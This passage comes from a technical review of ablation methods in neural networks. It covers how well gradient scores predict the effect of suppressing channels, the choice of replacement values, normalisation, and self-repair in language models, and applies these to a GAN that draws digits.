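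All the results use a fraction of 10%, which may be too small to remove the digit from a single layer or to change the colour across five layers. Suppressing increasing fractions of each layer would show how much can be suppressed before the digit becomes unrecognisable. It would also make the contrast with *GAN Dissection* easier to judge, because Bau and colleagues chose channels differently and used different generators and more complex images.

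To attribute the division between layers to the connection, researchers would need to compare ICGAN with a generator that lacks it. InfoGAN is a poor choice because its architecture and training also differ from ICGAN's. The variant of ICGAN without the connection is much closer, but Wang and colleagues report no ablation of it. The variant lacks colour control, but the test would still be possible because it compares two images from the same latent code, one before suppression and one after. If the variant also kept its background colour until the last two layers, the connection could not be the reason for the pattern.

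A more direct test would feed different codes to different layers, as the StyleGAN experiment did. For instance, the connection could give the last two layers the code for a green background while the rest of the generator receives the code for red. If the background came out green, this would show, without having to choose channels, that the last two layers can set the colour through the connection.

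Wang and colleagues also omit some details that affect what the results mean. They describe "suppressing" activations but do not give the replacement value or say whether they suppress a channel before or after the connection applies its scale and shift. If they suppress it before, the connection can still add $\beta(z)$ to the channel, which immediately restores some information from the latent code.

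The authors do not seem to have returned to these questions. José Oramas, the last author, lists the paper as a 2020 technical report, and none of the later titles on the same list, which runs to 2026, appears to follow up on the ablation. Zehao Wang, the first author, omits the paper from a personal publication list and now lists embodied AI and neural rendering as research interests. No other group appears to have published a replication.

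## How well does a gradient score predict the effect of suppression?

Choosing channels by gradient score works only if removing high-scoring channels changes the digit more than removing others. But a gradient describes the effect of a tiny change, and suppressing a channel can be a large change.

### From sensitivity to removal

Let $L(h)$ be the loss as a function of a single activation $h$, with the other activations in the same layer fixed. A first-order Taylor expansion replaces the curve of $L$ with its tangent at the current value of $h$. Following the tangent to zero gives

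$$L(0) - L(h) \approx -h\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial h}.$$

Setting an activation to zero therefore changes the loss by about minus the gradient times the activation. To estimate the change for a whole channel, we sum over all positions. Equation 7 leaves out the activations, so it measures sensitivity rather than the effect of removal. The difference can be large, as we can see by assigning activations to the three example channels.

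| Channel | Gradients | Activations | Equation 7 | Sum of gradient × activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4, −4, 4, −4 | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0 | 8 |
| B | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 0 |
| C | 3, 0, 0, 0 | 2, 2, 2, 2 | 0.75 | 6 |

Equation 7 ranks the channels B, C, A, and the new score reverses that order to A, C, B. Equation 7 puts channel B first, but suppressing B leaves the image unchanged because all its activations are already zero. We know this without using the approximation. Channels like B can easily occur in networks that use ReLU, an activation function that replaces negative values with zero.

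Channel A ranks highest because its negative gradients fall where it is inactive. If its activation were 1 everywhere, the products would sum to zero. That would be the correct change in the loss to first order, but one part of the digit could still get darker and another brighter.

Molchanov and colleagues derived their pruning score from the same expansion. The error of the estimate is the remainder of the expansion,

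$$R = \frac{h^2}{2}\,\frac{\partial^2 L}{\partial h^2},$$

with the second derivative taken at some point between 0 and $h$. They ignored this term mainly because it takes a lot of computation, and partly because they expected ReLU to keep it small.

### Estimates compared with actual removal

Molchanov and colleagues scored channels by the product of gradient and activation. Within the layers of VGG-16, the score's correlation with the effect of actual removal averaged 0.73, ranging from 0.95 in the first layer to 0.54 in the eighth. The averages for four other combinations of network and dataset ranged from 0.58 to 0.81. A channel's mean activation, which uses no gradient, had a correlation of 0.56 on the same VGG-16 but 0.09 on a network trained on ImageNet. They did not test the gradient without the activation, so their results support the product but not equation 7.

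Ye (2026), in *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats*, tested gradient size alone, using gradients with respect to weights rather than activations. Ye trained small transformers, each with 20 components in four layers, to reverse or sort lists of numbers. Ye then set each component's output to zero in turn and measured the loss of accuracy on lists longer than those in training. The rank correlation between gradient size and lost accuracy averaged 0.73 for reversing and 0.34 for sorting.

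In the sorting networks, the gradient overrated components in the second layer and underrated those in the last. Ye ranked the components from all layers in one list, even though the average gradient in the last layer was less than a third of that in the second. Ranking components within each layer would remove the part of the error that comes from this difference.

Most later tests concern attribution patching, which estimates the result of activation patching in language models. If $a$ is an activation and $a'$ is its value in a run on another prompt, the estimated effect of replacing $a$ with $a'$ is $(a' - a)$ times the gradient. Setting $a' = 0$ gives the suppression formula derived above.

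Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, compared the estimates with actual patching of the connections between components in a small language model that completes documentation for Python code. The estimates accounted for 27% of the variation in the measured effects ($R^2 = 0.27$). The line of best fit had a slope of 0.531, which they took to mean that the estimates were about twice as large as the true effects.

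The slope is weak evidence for this. In an ordinary least-squares fit, the slope is the correlation multiplied by the ratio of the two standard deviations. The correlation here is $\sqrt{0.27} \approx 0.52$, so the ratio is about 1.02. Since the estimates and the true effects were almost equally spread out, the weak correlation alone would produce a slope of about a half.

Despite the weak agreement, the estimates were useful for finding important connections. Estimates too rough to measure the effect of a single connection can still separate most of the important ones from the rest. On two of three tasks, Syed and colleagues used the estimates to recover the connections that earlier researchers had identified, and did so more accurately than a slower search based on actual patching.

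The closest test to one on an image generator used two robot-control models, GR00T N1.7 and π0.5, which generate movements from noise by a method related to diffusion. Wulff and Cangelosi (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, changed the written instructions and compared the effects estimated by attribution patching with those measured by activation patching in the layers that generate the movements. The estimates closely followed the measured effects in GR00T N1.7 but not in π0.5. Good agreement in one generative model therefore does not guarantee good agreement in another, even for the same task.

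### Saturation, cancellation and curvature

The tangent is misleading when the curve bends between the current activation and zero. One cause is saturation, where an activation has pushed a later function into a flat region. Suppose a pixel's brightness is $\sigma(h)$, where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, whose output lies between 0 and 1, and $h = 6$. The brightness is 0.998 and the gradient is only 0.0025, so the estimated drop from setting $h$ to zero is $6 \times 0.0025 = 0.015$. The actual drop is about 0.5, because $\sigma(0) = 0.5$, and this is more than thirty times the estimate.

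If a generator ends with a sigmoid, the gradient can understate effects on white pixels, because the sigmoid is nearly flat there. This matters for the loss based on a masked copy, which gives white pixels the most weight. A ReLU can hide an effect from the gradient completely. If a channel keeps a later channel below zero, its gradient through that later channel is zero, even though removing the earlier channel could switch the later one on.

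Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) found in *AtP* that attention weights in language models can saturate. These weights control how much an attention layer draws on each word. A weight near 0 or 1 barely responds to a small change in the activation, but replacing the activation outright can change the weight completely.

They also describe cancellation between paths. Suppose a channel brightens the digit by 10 units through one later layer and darkens it by 9 units through another. Removing the channel changes the brightness by 1 unit. If the tangent overstates the darkening by 10%, it gives 9.9, and the estimated net effect is 0.1, which is ten times too small. This is a different problem from the cancellation between positions in equation 7, and multiplying by the activation does not solve it.

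A third source of error is curvature later in the network, including in the loss. Suppose a channel supplies the whole brightness of one digit pixel, so that $x = h$. The loss based on a masked copy is then $\tfrac{1}{2}h^2$, and its gradient is $h$. The estimated change from removing the channel is $-h^2$, twice the true change of $-\tfrac{1}{2}h^2$.

Most channels would supply only part of the brightness. Let $S$ be the sum of the squared pixel values in the digit. If a channel supplies a share $s$ of every digit pixel and the later layers are linear, then

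$$\text{estimate} = -sS, \qquad \text{true change} = -\left(s - \tfrac{1}{2}s^2\right)S.$$

The estimate is about 5% too large for a share of a tenth and 33% too large for a share of a half. It still ranks these channels correctly, because both expressions grow in size with $s$ up to 1.

Syed and colleagues saw a similar curve in their language model. As they gradually moved one activation from its old value to its new one, the effect grew more and more slowly, so the initial slope overestimated the final change.

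They also point out that some losses make attribution patching useless. If the loss measures how far the output is from the unaltered output, it starts at its minimum of zero, where every gradient is zero. The same would happen in an image generator if the loss compared the new image with the original. The masked copy avoids this because it already differs from the original image.

### Repairing the first-order estimate

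Kramár and colleagues correct for saturation and cancellation separately. For saturation, they calculate the exact attention weights after the change and use the gradient only for the rest of the network. Doing this for all the relevant activations takes less computation than two extra runs of the model. In the sigmoid example, this would mean calculating $\sigma(6)$ and $\sigma(0)$ directly, which gives the correct drop of about 0.5.

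A method called GradDrop deals with cancellation by repeating the backward pass once for each layer, each time blocking the gradient through that layer. It then averages the absolute values of the estimates and rescales the result. In the example with two paths, blocking the darkening path gives an estimate of 10, so the channel no longer looks unimportant.

The evidence that cancellation was the cause comes from three neurons whose estimates improved most with GradDrop. In two of them, the effect on the direct path to the output was 5 and 12 times the total effect, so other paths must have cancelled most of it. The third had no direct path, so any cancellation must have been between indirect paths.

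GradDrop depends on the residual connections in transformers, which carry activations past each layer unchanged. A plain chain of layers has no such connections, so blocking one layer's gradient would reduce the estimates for all earlier channels to zero. GradDrop would work on a generator only if the generator had similar connections or if a researcher blocked only some of a layer's channels at a time.

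Kramár and colleagues check the estimates by sorting the components by estimated effect and patching them one by one from the top. This identifies components whose effects were overestimated, but it can miss components further down the list whose effects were underestimated. They therefore also patch random groups of the remaining components and use the results to calculate an upper limit on the largest effect they could have missed.

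They tested these methods on Pythia language models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. Attribution patching found the most important components with less compute than the other fast methods they tried, and their corrections usually improved it further. GradDrop helped less when they averaged over many prompts, because cancellation tended to depend on the particular prompt. A ranking from a single image, such as equation 7 produces, has no such averaging to reduce errors from cancellation.

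### Adding the second derivative

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, estimate the leading part of the error directly. Let $M(a)$ be a score computed from the model's output, as a function of the activations $a$ of one component, and let $\delta$ be the change to them. For suppression, $\delta = -a$. The true effect is

$$M(a+\delta) - M(a) = \hat{\Delta} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top} H\,\delta + \Phi(\delta), \qquad \hat{\Delta} = \nabla_a M \cdot \delta.$$

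Here $\hat{\Delta}$ is the first-order estimate. The Hessian $H$ is the table of second derivatives of $M$ with respect to $a$, which describes how the gradient changes with the activations. The last term, $\Phi(\delta)$, is the remainder after the first two terms. If the second derivatives change smoothly, this remainder grows at most with the cube of the size of $\delta$.

The corrected estimate is $\hat{\Delta} + \tfrac{1}{2}\delta^{\top}H\delta$. For the single digit pixel, $\delta = -h$ and $H = 1$, so the correction adds $\tfrac{1}{2}h^2$ to the estimate of $-h^2$. This gives $-\tfrac{1}{2}h^2$, which is exact.

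The full Hessian is far too large to compute for a big model, but the correction needs only its product with $\delta$. Backpropagation gives the gradient, and differentiating $\nabla_a M \cdot \delta$ gives $H\delta$. In the models Zhang and Wang timed, this took just under three times as long as ordinary attribution patching.

A correction that uses only the local curvature, the bend in the altered neuron's own activation function, takes less compute, but Zhang and Wang found that it gave errors of more than 750%, much worse than no correction. In three model families, the curvature of the whole network's response was 2 to 66 times larger than the local curvature, and the two were almost uncorrelated (0.04). The error depends mainly on how later layers respond to the change, so the shape of the activation function at one channel predicts it poorly.

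To find the estimates that need correction, they define a reliability score,

$$\tilde{R} = \frac{|\delta^{\top}H\delta|}{2|\hat{\Delta}|},$$

which compares the second-order term with the first-order estimate. A value near 0 suggests that the estimate is accurate, and a value near 1 means that the error could be as large as the estimate. For the channel that supplies a share $s$ of the digit's brightness, $\tilde{R}$ is $s/2$.

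On Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 flagged 89% of the estimates that were wrong by more than half. But only 36% of the estimates above the threshold were that wrong, so the score is better for choosing which estimates to check than for rejecting them. On GPT-2, correcting only the components above a threshold of 0.1 gave 97% of the improvement from correcting every component and used 28% of the compute.

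The correction reduced the median error for attention heads by 72% to 90%, but its results varied much more for the five heads with the largest true effects. The table gives the average error for these five heads as a percentage of the range of true effects. In the name task, the model has to complete a sentence with the right person's name, and in the fact task it has to complete a factual statement. The last column shows the error when $\delta$ is divided into five equal steps and a new gradient and correction are computed at each one.

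| Model and task | Gradient only | One correction | Five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, names | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 |
| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 51.7 | 43.2 | 40.7 |
| Pythia-410M, facts | 68.7 | 65.6 | 64.4 |

On the name task in Pythia-410M, a single correction more than doubled the error because the changes were too large for a second-order approximation. Using five steps fixed this, but on the fact tasks five steps still left most of the error. In theory, error from smooth curvature should shrink with the square of the number of steps, so something else probably contributes to the remaining error.

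One of GPT-2's 144 heads had the seventh largest effect on the name task but ranked 27th by gradient score, because the gradient estimate was 4.4 times too small. The correction raised it to 12th. Its reliability score was 1.32, so a researcher using the threshold of 0.3 would have known to check it.

When Zhang and Wang suppressed activations by setting them to zero, the median error of the first-order estimate was between 9% and 19% in five tests, and the correction reduced it by 50% to 88%. In Pythia-410M, the median error was 35% for neurons measured before their activation function and 4% for neurons measured after it. A channel's score may therefore be much more accurate if the researcher both takes the gradient and suppresses the channel after the activation function.

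Second derivatives alone are not enough. Optimal Brain Damage, a pruning method from 1990, uses them and drops the first-order term because training pushes the gradient of the training loss towards zero. In VGG-16, Molchanov and colleagues found that the method's scores had an average within-layer correlation of 0.59 with the effect of actual removal, compared with 0.73 for their first-order score. Dropping the first-order term would make even less sense when scoring for a concept, because the generator was not trained to minimise the loss based on the masked copy.

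Another way to correct the estimates is to measure a few effects exactly. In *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) found that many errors on a single prompt have the same sign. They patched a small sample of neurons, took the median error, and added it to all the estimates they had not checked. They used the remaining computing time to patch the neurons with the largest estimates. In Gemma-2-9B, this reduced the average error by 17% to 26% compared with using the same computing time to patch only the neurons with the largest estimates.

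The sample has to be representative. When Zhang and colleagues instead took the median error from the neurons with the largest estimates, the average error rose in eight of nine tests. The method is more useful for estimating the sizes of effects than for ranking them, since adding the same number to every estimate does not change their order. Both approaches already found nearly all of the ten largest effects.

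### Suppressing many channels together

Equation 7 scores each channel separately, but the procedure suppresses a tenth of a layer's channels at once. To first order, the channels' effects add up. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) prove this for parts of a language model's internal state in *Whose Effect Is It?*. They also point out that one part can have a larger effect than the whole if the other parts push the output in the opposite direction.

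Rankings that ignore the sign can select channels whose effects cancel. Suppose removing one channel raises the loss by 8 and removing another lowers it by 7. Both rank highly, but removing them together raises the loss by only 1. Removing two lower-ranked channels that each raise the loss by 3 when removed would raise it by 6.

Interactions between channels add further errors, which would remain even if each channel's effect were measured exactly. If ten channels each supply a tenth of the digit's brightness, removing any one of them alone lowers the masked-copy loss by $0.095S$. These effects add up to $0.95S$, but removing all ten together lowers the loss by only $0.5S$, which is its full starting value.

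The combined effect can also be larger than the sum of the individual effects. In Ye's sorting networks, removing one of the overrated components lowered accuracy by 3.1 percentage points on average, and removing them together lowered it by 43.8. Ye describes this as 14 times what the individual results predict, but that ratio compares the joint loss with the average for one component, not with the sum, so it partly reflects the number of components removed. According to Ye, the joint loss is larger because the components can compensate for each other, which no score for a single component can detect.

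### What carries over to image generators

The first-order formula and its second-order correction hold for any network that is smooth enough, whatever its output. The measured correlations and error reductions may not generalize as widely. Those of Molchanov and colleagues come from image classifiers, and almost all the rest come from transformers that process language. None comes from an image generator, so the accuracy of equation 7 for the digit generator is unknown.

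The second-order correction might also work less well in generators with ReLU. Zhang and Wang's analysis assumes smooth activation functions, which many language models have. ReLU is linear on either side of zero, so its second derivative is zero everywhere except at the corner. The Hessian would capture the curvature of the loss and of a sigmoid at the output, but not the effect of a later channel switching on or off. This also weakens the argument that ReLU makes the remainder small, because a function can have no curvature at the current activation and still change slope before the activation reaches zero. Taking several steps toward zero would help, since the gradient changes once the activation passes the corner.

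Gradient-ranked ablation ends with actual suppression, so a bad score cannot create a change in the final image that suppression did not cause. It can, however, select silent channels or miss important ones, which would make a layer look less important than it is. Errors in the score are therefore unlikely to undermine Wang and colleagues' finding that early layers affect the digit's shape. They cast more doubt on the finding that suppressing channels in a single layer could not remove the digit, because a better choice of channels might have removed it.

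Bau and colleagues avoided this weakness in their image generators by choosing channels according to the measured effect of ablating them. They gave each channel a number between 0 and 1 that set how strongly to ablate it, and adjusted all the numbers together to maximize the average effect on an object, such as a tree. A penalty on large numbers kept the selected set small. They repeated this over many latent codes and image positions, then ranked the channels by their final numbers. This method also uses gradients, but it computes them at many degrees of ablation and with other channels partly ablated, so saturation and interactions can influence the ranking.

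The generator that draws digits is small enough for an even simpler check. A researcher could suppress each channel in turn on a few hundred images, record how much the digit's pixels change, and calculate the rank correlation between those changes and the scores from equation 7 in each layer.

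## Does the way of suppressing matter, and can the network compensate?

After ranking the channels, a researcher has to choose what to replace the selected ones with. This choice can determine whether the digit still appears in the output, because setting a channel to zero can have no effect or can do more than remove the channel's information. Later layers can also compensate for the change, so removing an important channel may have little visible effect.

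### Choosing a replacement value

Suppose a generator draws all ten digits equally often, and consider two of its channels, P and Q. P averages 5 and stays between 4.8 and 5.2 in every image. Q is 5 when the digit is a 7 and 0 otherwise. In one image of a 3, P is 5.2 and Q is 0. The table shows how much four common replacements change each channel.

| Replacement | Change to P | Change to Q |
|---|---|---|
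| Zero | −5.2 | 0 |
| Mean over many images | −0.2 | +0.5 |
| Value from an image of a 7 | between −0.4 and 0 | +5 |
| Half the current value | −2.6 | 0 |

Setting a channel to zero shows what happens when the later layers receive nothing from it. Q is usually zero already, so the image of the 3 doesn't change. P is never zero in normal use. If the next layer sets the brightness of a pixel to P minus 4.5, the brightness is normally between 0.3 and 0.7, but with P at zero it becomes −4.5. P's baseline of 5 is the same in every image, so it contains no information about the digit, but removing it could still ruin the digit.

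*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), a study of language models, calls zero an arbitrary value for this reason and repeats its main experiments with means. In *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024), the researchers had to keep more parts of a model to preserve its performance when they used zero to decide which parts to remove. In their view, zeroing even an irrelevant part can push later, relevant parts into unfamiliar states.

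Replacing a channel with its mean keeps the baseline and removes only what varies between images. This tests how much the output depends on the channel's information about this particular image. But the mean can be a value the channel never takes. Q is always 0 or 5, so its mean of 0.5 could add a faint trace of a 7 to the image of a 3. Channels like Q exist in real generators. *Interpreting Class Conditional GANs with Channel Awareness* found that only some channels are active when a class-conditional GAN draws a particular class, and that the others barely affect the image.

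A value copied from another sample is always one that the channel can take. If the sample is random, the replacement tests whether the output depends on the channel matching the rest of the image. A matched sample allows a narrower test. In the digit generator, a researcher could change only the ten numbers in the latent code that specify the digit, keep the colour and noise, and copy the selected channels from the new run. This would test whether those channels hold information about which digit to draw. However, the combination of channel values can still be abnormal, with a tenth of the channels set for a 7 and the rest for a 3.

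Scaling a channel down, for example to half its value, tests how the output changes as the channel weakens. Researchers also scale down GAN channels that cause visual faults. Scaling preserves the channel's pattern, so a digit that survives may need only a weaker version of that pattern. Scaling can also push a channel outside its normal range, as it does for P at 2.6.

### A value that does the least damage

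*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) distinguishes two ways in which a replacement can harm the output. *Deletion* removes information that later layers use. *Spoofing* inserts false information, which either makes the network treat the input as a different one or creates a conflict that did not occur in training. Only deletion is relevant to measuring what a component contributes.

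Their method therefore looks for the constant that does the least damage on average. Applied to an image generator, it would use

$$a^* = \arg\min_a g(a), \qquad g(a) = \mathbb{E}_z \, \|G_a(z) - G(z)\|^2,$$

where $G(z)$ is the original image for latent code $z$ and $G_a(z)$ is the image with the channel set to $a$. Like zero and the mean, $a^*$ is the same for every image, so it removes all of the channel's information about the image. No other replacement that is independent of the image can do less damage on average. A random replacement has an expected damage equal to the average of $g(a)$ over the values it might take, and an average can't be lower than the minimum.

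Li and Janson compared ways of replacing a component's output in GPT-2 on the name task. For the median component, an optimised constant did 11% as much damage as zero, 18% as much as a random sample, and 33% as much as the mean. Most of the damage from zeroing a typical component therefore came from the inserted value rather than the loss of information.

The choice of replacement value also changed which components looked important. Li and Janson compared each method's ranking of components with a reference ranking that used replacements from matched prompts. The rank correlation was 0.59 for zero ablation, 0.83 for the mean and 0.91 for the optimised constant. A comparison of layers in an image generator could be just as sensitive to the replacement value.

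The optimised constant has limits too. It may fall outside the channel's normal range, and Li and Janson accept that some spoofing can remain if every possible value carries information to the later layers. The constant also depends on how damage is measured, so a researcher who wants to remove the digit without disturbing the background would have to measure damage on the background pixels alone.

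### Normalisation after suppression

Normalisation layers can undo part of a suppression. Suppose a channel in StyleGAN has the values 2, 4, 6 and 8 just before normalisation. Halving them gives 1, 2, 3 and 4, but normalising either set to zero mean and unit variance gives −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. Scaling the channel down at this point therefore has no effect. Setting all four values to zero or to their mean of 5 removes the pattern, and both give the same result after normalisation.

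Normalisation can also strengthen what remains in the next layer. If two channels each supply half of the same stroke, removing one halves the stroke's strength, and normalising the combined channel restores it to full strength. Wang and colleagues left this kind of normalisation out of their digit generator, so it can't explain why their digits survived suppression.

In language models, every component adds its output to a running total, the residual stream. Before the model converts this total into a score, or logit, for each possible next word, a step called LayerNorm divides it by a number $S$ proportional to its size. The *direct effect* of a component is the amount that its own output adds to the logit of the correct word. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, derive the change in that logit when they ablate a component and nothing else responds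 except LayerNorm:

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta DE.$$

Here $S'$ is the new value of $S$, and $\Delta DE$ is the change in the component's direct effect. If the logit is 10, the component contributed 1 of it, and $S/S' = 1.05$, then removing the component changes the logit by $0.5 - 1.05 = -0.55$. LayerNorm offsets almost half of the loss by making everything else 5% larger. With a ratio of 1.15, the logit would rise by 0.35 even though the component had contributed positively to it.

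Rushing and Nanda tested this on one attention head (a part of a layer that copies information between words) in a Pythia model with 160 million parameters. Among the words to which the head contributed most, LayerNorm enlarged the remaining signal for 91% when they replaced the head's output with a random sample, 99% when they used the mean and 100% when they used zero. Zeroing another head in the last layer sometimes raised the correct logit, even though that head's direct effect was also to raise it. They recommend either not replacing outputs with zero or holding the normalisation fixed during ablation.

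### How later layers offset a removal

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues found in *The Hydra Effect* (2023) that other layers also change their contributions after an ablation. They gave a 7-billion-parameter language model the beginnings of factual statements and measured how much each layer contributed directly to the model's top-ranked next word. They then replaced the output of one attention layer with its outputs on 15 other prompts.

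In McGrath and colleagues' examples, one later attention layer contributed much more after the ablation, while the other attention layers hardly changed. The paper calls this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads when one was cut off. Several late MLP layers, which normally lowered the logit of the preferred word, lowered it less after the ablation. The compensation was only partial, and on average the logit still fell.

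Dropout cannot explain this, because the model was trained without it. Dropout randomly switches off parts of a network during training, which trains the network to work without them.

Rushing and Nanda call such compensation *self-repair* and define it as $\Delta\text{logit} - \Delta DE$, the change in the logit minus the change in the head's direct effect. If a head has a direct effect of 0.5 and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is $-0.2 - (-0.5) = 0.3$. They ablated single heads in several families of language models on ordinary training text. Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, but the amount varied greatly from word to word and sometimes exceeded the head's direct effect. They concluded that self-repair was unlikely to have a single explanation.

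Rushing and Nanda identify one self-repair mechanism, *anti-erasure*, that doesn't need a backup component. Suppose one component adds 10 to a logit and a later component that depends on it subtracts 7. Removing the first component also ends the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 3. Self-repair has offset 7 of the 10, although no component has taken over the lost function. They found that a small number of neurons often accounted for much of this effect, but the neurons differed between prompts.

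Attention layers can also compensate for suppression. The weights they give to different words must add up to one, so lowering one weight raises others. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) reports self-repair among attention scores, from which these weights are computed, in Gemma, Llama and Qwen models. Text-to-image generators that use attention to read the prompt have the same constraint. If a prompt contains both "red" and "crimson", suppressing the attention to one word could increase the attention to the other.

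### Ablation as a dose

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that self-repair has a single explanation: components that appear to compensate were already opposing the ablated component in the intact network, and ablation only weakens that opposition. A single ablation can't show this because it measures the network only before and after, so they changed the signal gradually.

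Their four language models, each with 7 to 9 billion parameters, had to judge statements as true or false. Each true statement had a false partner that differed in one fact. In each model, Ahmad and colleagues identified one or two neurons, which they call the core, that accounted for 53% to 57% of the model's preference for the right answer. If $a$ is a core neuron's activation on a statement and $a'$ is its activation on the partner, then

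$$m = \frac{a + a'}{2}, \qquad \Delta = a' - a, \qquad \lambda(v) = \frac{2(m - v)}{\Delta}.$$

Here $v$ is the replacement value and $\lambda$ is the dose. A dose of 1 leaves the neuron unchanged, 0 sets it halfway between its values on the two statements, and −1 sets it to its value on the partner statement.

Any replacement value corresponds to some dose, but the dose can differ between pairs. Suppose a neuron is at 5 on one statement and 1 on its partner. Setting it to zero is a dose of −1.5, which overshoots the partner's value. For a pair with activations of 1 and −1, zero is a dose of 0. Setting the neuron to its mean can give an even more extreme dose. If the activations are 3.1 and 2.9 and the mean over all statements is 3.5, the dose is 5. Ahmad and colleagues measured doses with magnitudes as large as 5.1 from mean ablation.

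They then measured how the contributions of later units depended on the dose. To measure a unit's contribution $E_r$, they replaced its activation with the one it had on the partner statement, and recorded how much the model's preference for the right answer fell. A negative contribution means that the unit was working against the right answer. They propose the affine law

$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r\lambda,$$

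where $\text{own}_r$ is the part of the contribution that doesn't depend on the core, and $\gamma_r$ is a fixed slope. A unit with a negative slope is a *counterweight*, which contributes more as the core's signal weakens. A unit with a positive slope is a *relay*, which contributes less.

A counterweight can look like compensation. One neuron in Mistral-7B, with an own part of about −0.39 and a slope of about −0.40, lowers the preference for the right answer by 0.79 in the intact model and by only 0.39 at a dose of 0. It opposes the right answer in both states, but a researcher who compared only these two states would see its contribution rise by 0.40 and might conclude that it was compensating for the suppression.

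Ahmad and colleagues report that 68 of the 81 later units they tested follow the law, 52 as counterweights and 16 as relays. They count a unit among the 68 if its slope is reliably different from zero, which doesn't test whether its response is a straight line. They tested that separately at doses of 0.5 and −0.5, which they had kept out of the fit. Straight lines explained 65% to 91% of the variation in contributions at these doses, depending on the model. Curves with a quadratic term did clearly better, with less than a sixth of the total squared error. The response is therefore smooth and roughly linear, but slightly curved.

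The law also doesn't cover the most extreme zero and mean ablations, because responses level off beyond a dose of −1. The large share of counterweights may not be typical, because Ahmad and colleagues chose units whose outputs make words related to truth and falsity more or less likely.

The evidence is firmer that the opposition exists before ablation, because many of these units already opposed the right answer when measured in the intact models. The size of a unit's slope also correlated with how closely its input weights matched the core's output weights (rank correlations of 0.55 to 0.82), as expected if the connection is a fixed property of the network. This correlation is only partial support, because the weights predicted a unit's effect in the intact model about equally well.

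### Dormant backups or standing opposition?

On a rival account, some components are nearly inactive until another component fails. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) studied the name task in GPT-2, where earlier researchers had identified three main heads and eight backups. Removing the three main heads reduced the model's preference for the right name only from 2.57 to 2.29, because the backups' direct contribution rose from 0.57 to 1.68. When Gong and colleagues held the backups at their original outputs, the preference fell by a further 0.57, so the change in the backups had been offsetting real damage.

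A perfectly dormant backup can provably have the same activation, gradient and ablation effect in the intact network as an irrelevant component, so no score based only on these measurements, including the gradient score of Wang and colleagues, can tell the two apart. Gong and colleagues instead measure the effect of ablating each head before and after removing the main heads, and rank heads by how much the effect increases. Given a randomly chosen backup and another randomly chosen head, this method ranks the backup higher 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best score from the intact model.

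The two accounts overlap, because a unit can look dormant in the intact network and still follow the affine law exactly. For example, a unit with an own part of 0.5 and a slope of −0.5 contributes nothing at a dose of 1 and 0.5 at a dose of 0. Intermediate doses can help separate the accounts. As the dose falls, a standing connection should produce a gradual rise, whereas a backup that switches on should stay flat and then jump.

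Ahmad and colleagues ran this test on GPT-2's name task, changing two of the main heads. Seven of the ten later heads they could test followed the law, all as counterweights, and five of those seven had been labelled as backups. Two other backups showed no reliable response. This result favours standing opposition as the explanation for several of the best-known cases of self-repair. But they acknowledge that they haven't ruled out components that become active only after an ablation, so their evidence doesn't fully support the claim of a single explanation.

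The studies also give very different figures for normalisation.

| Study | Intervention | Measured quantity | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rushing and Nanda | Replace single heads with random samples | Share of a head's direct effect that LayerNorm offsets | About 30% |
| Gong and colleagues | Remove three heads | Share of the backups' growth that remains with normalisation fixed | About 80% |
| Ahmad and colleagues | Move core neurons towards or past the partner's value | Share of a later neuron's response that normalisation could explain | At most 4.5% |

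These results are compatible because they measure different things. Rushing and Nanda call their figure a rough indication because they had to cap extreme values, and elsewhere they describe it as a share of self-repair, which is a different quantity. The figure from Ahmad and colleagues comes from swapping a signal in three neurons in three models, which need not shrink the residual stream the way deleting a signal usually does. They state that the figure doesn't apply to deletion, so it gives no reason to ignore normalisation when suppressing channels by setting them to zero.

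### What a null result from one layer means

All this evidence on compensation comes from language models. A literature search found no test of it in an image generator. The closest results show only that removing channels can have little effect. In *On the Units of GANs*, ablating 20 random channels left the Fréchet Inception Distance almost unchanged (52.27, compared with 52.87 for the original images). Those channels may have been inactive or unimportant, so the result is not evidence of compensation.

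Anti-erasure could occur in an image generator, because it requires only that one channel brightens part of a digit and a later channel that depends on the first darkens the same part. But self-repair, as Rushing and Nanda define it, depends on a direct effect, which exists because the residual stream carries each component's output to the end of the model. An early channel in a plain chain of layers has no such direct route to the image.

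The freezing test of Gong and colleagues would still work with some changes. A researcher would suppress the top channels in an early layer of the digit generator and hold a few later channels at their values from the original run. Only a few can be held, because holding every channel of a later layer would restore the original image. If the digit became less recognisable than when those channels were free to change, their response must have been offsetting the damage. If it became more recognisable, the result would be ambiguous, because the held channels also restore some of the original information about the digit.

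The digit may therefore have survived Wang and colleagues' single-layer tests because later layers compensated for the suppression. It could also have survived because the suppressed channels were inactive, other layers held copies of the information, or the latent code was fed in again, so its survival doesn't show that each layer contributes little to its shape.

The labels in Wang and colleagues' ablation figure show that some of the generator's layers belong to residual blocks. If these blocks have the usual residual connections, the digit could also survive suppression inside a block without any later layer having to compensate.

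## Why do layer-wise and accumulative ablation give different answers?

Wang and colleagues found that the digit survived in their generator when they suppressed the top tenth of the channels in any one layer. They write that the digit cannot be ablated "only from one layer", which implies that it disappeared when they suppressed several layers together. Several very different generators would give this pair of results. Distributed encoding, in which no single layer or small set of channels accounts for the digit, is a natural explanation, but a few toy examples show others.

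### Four toy generators

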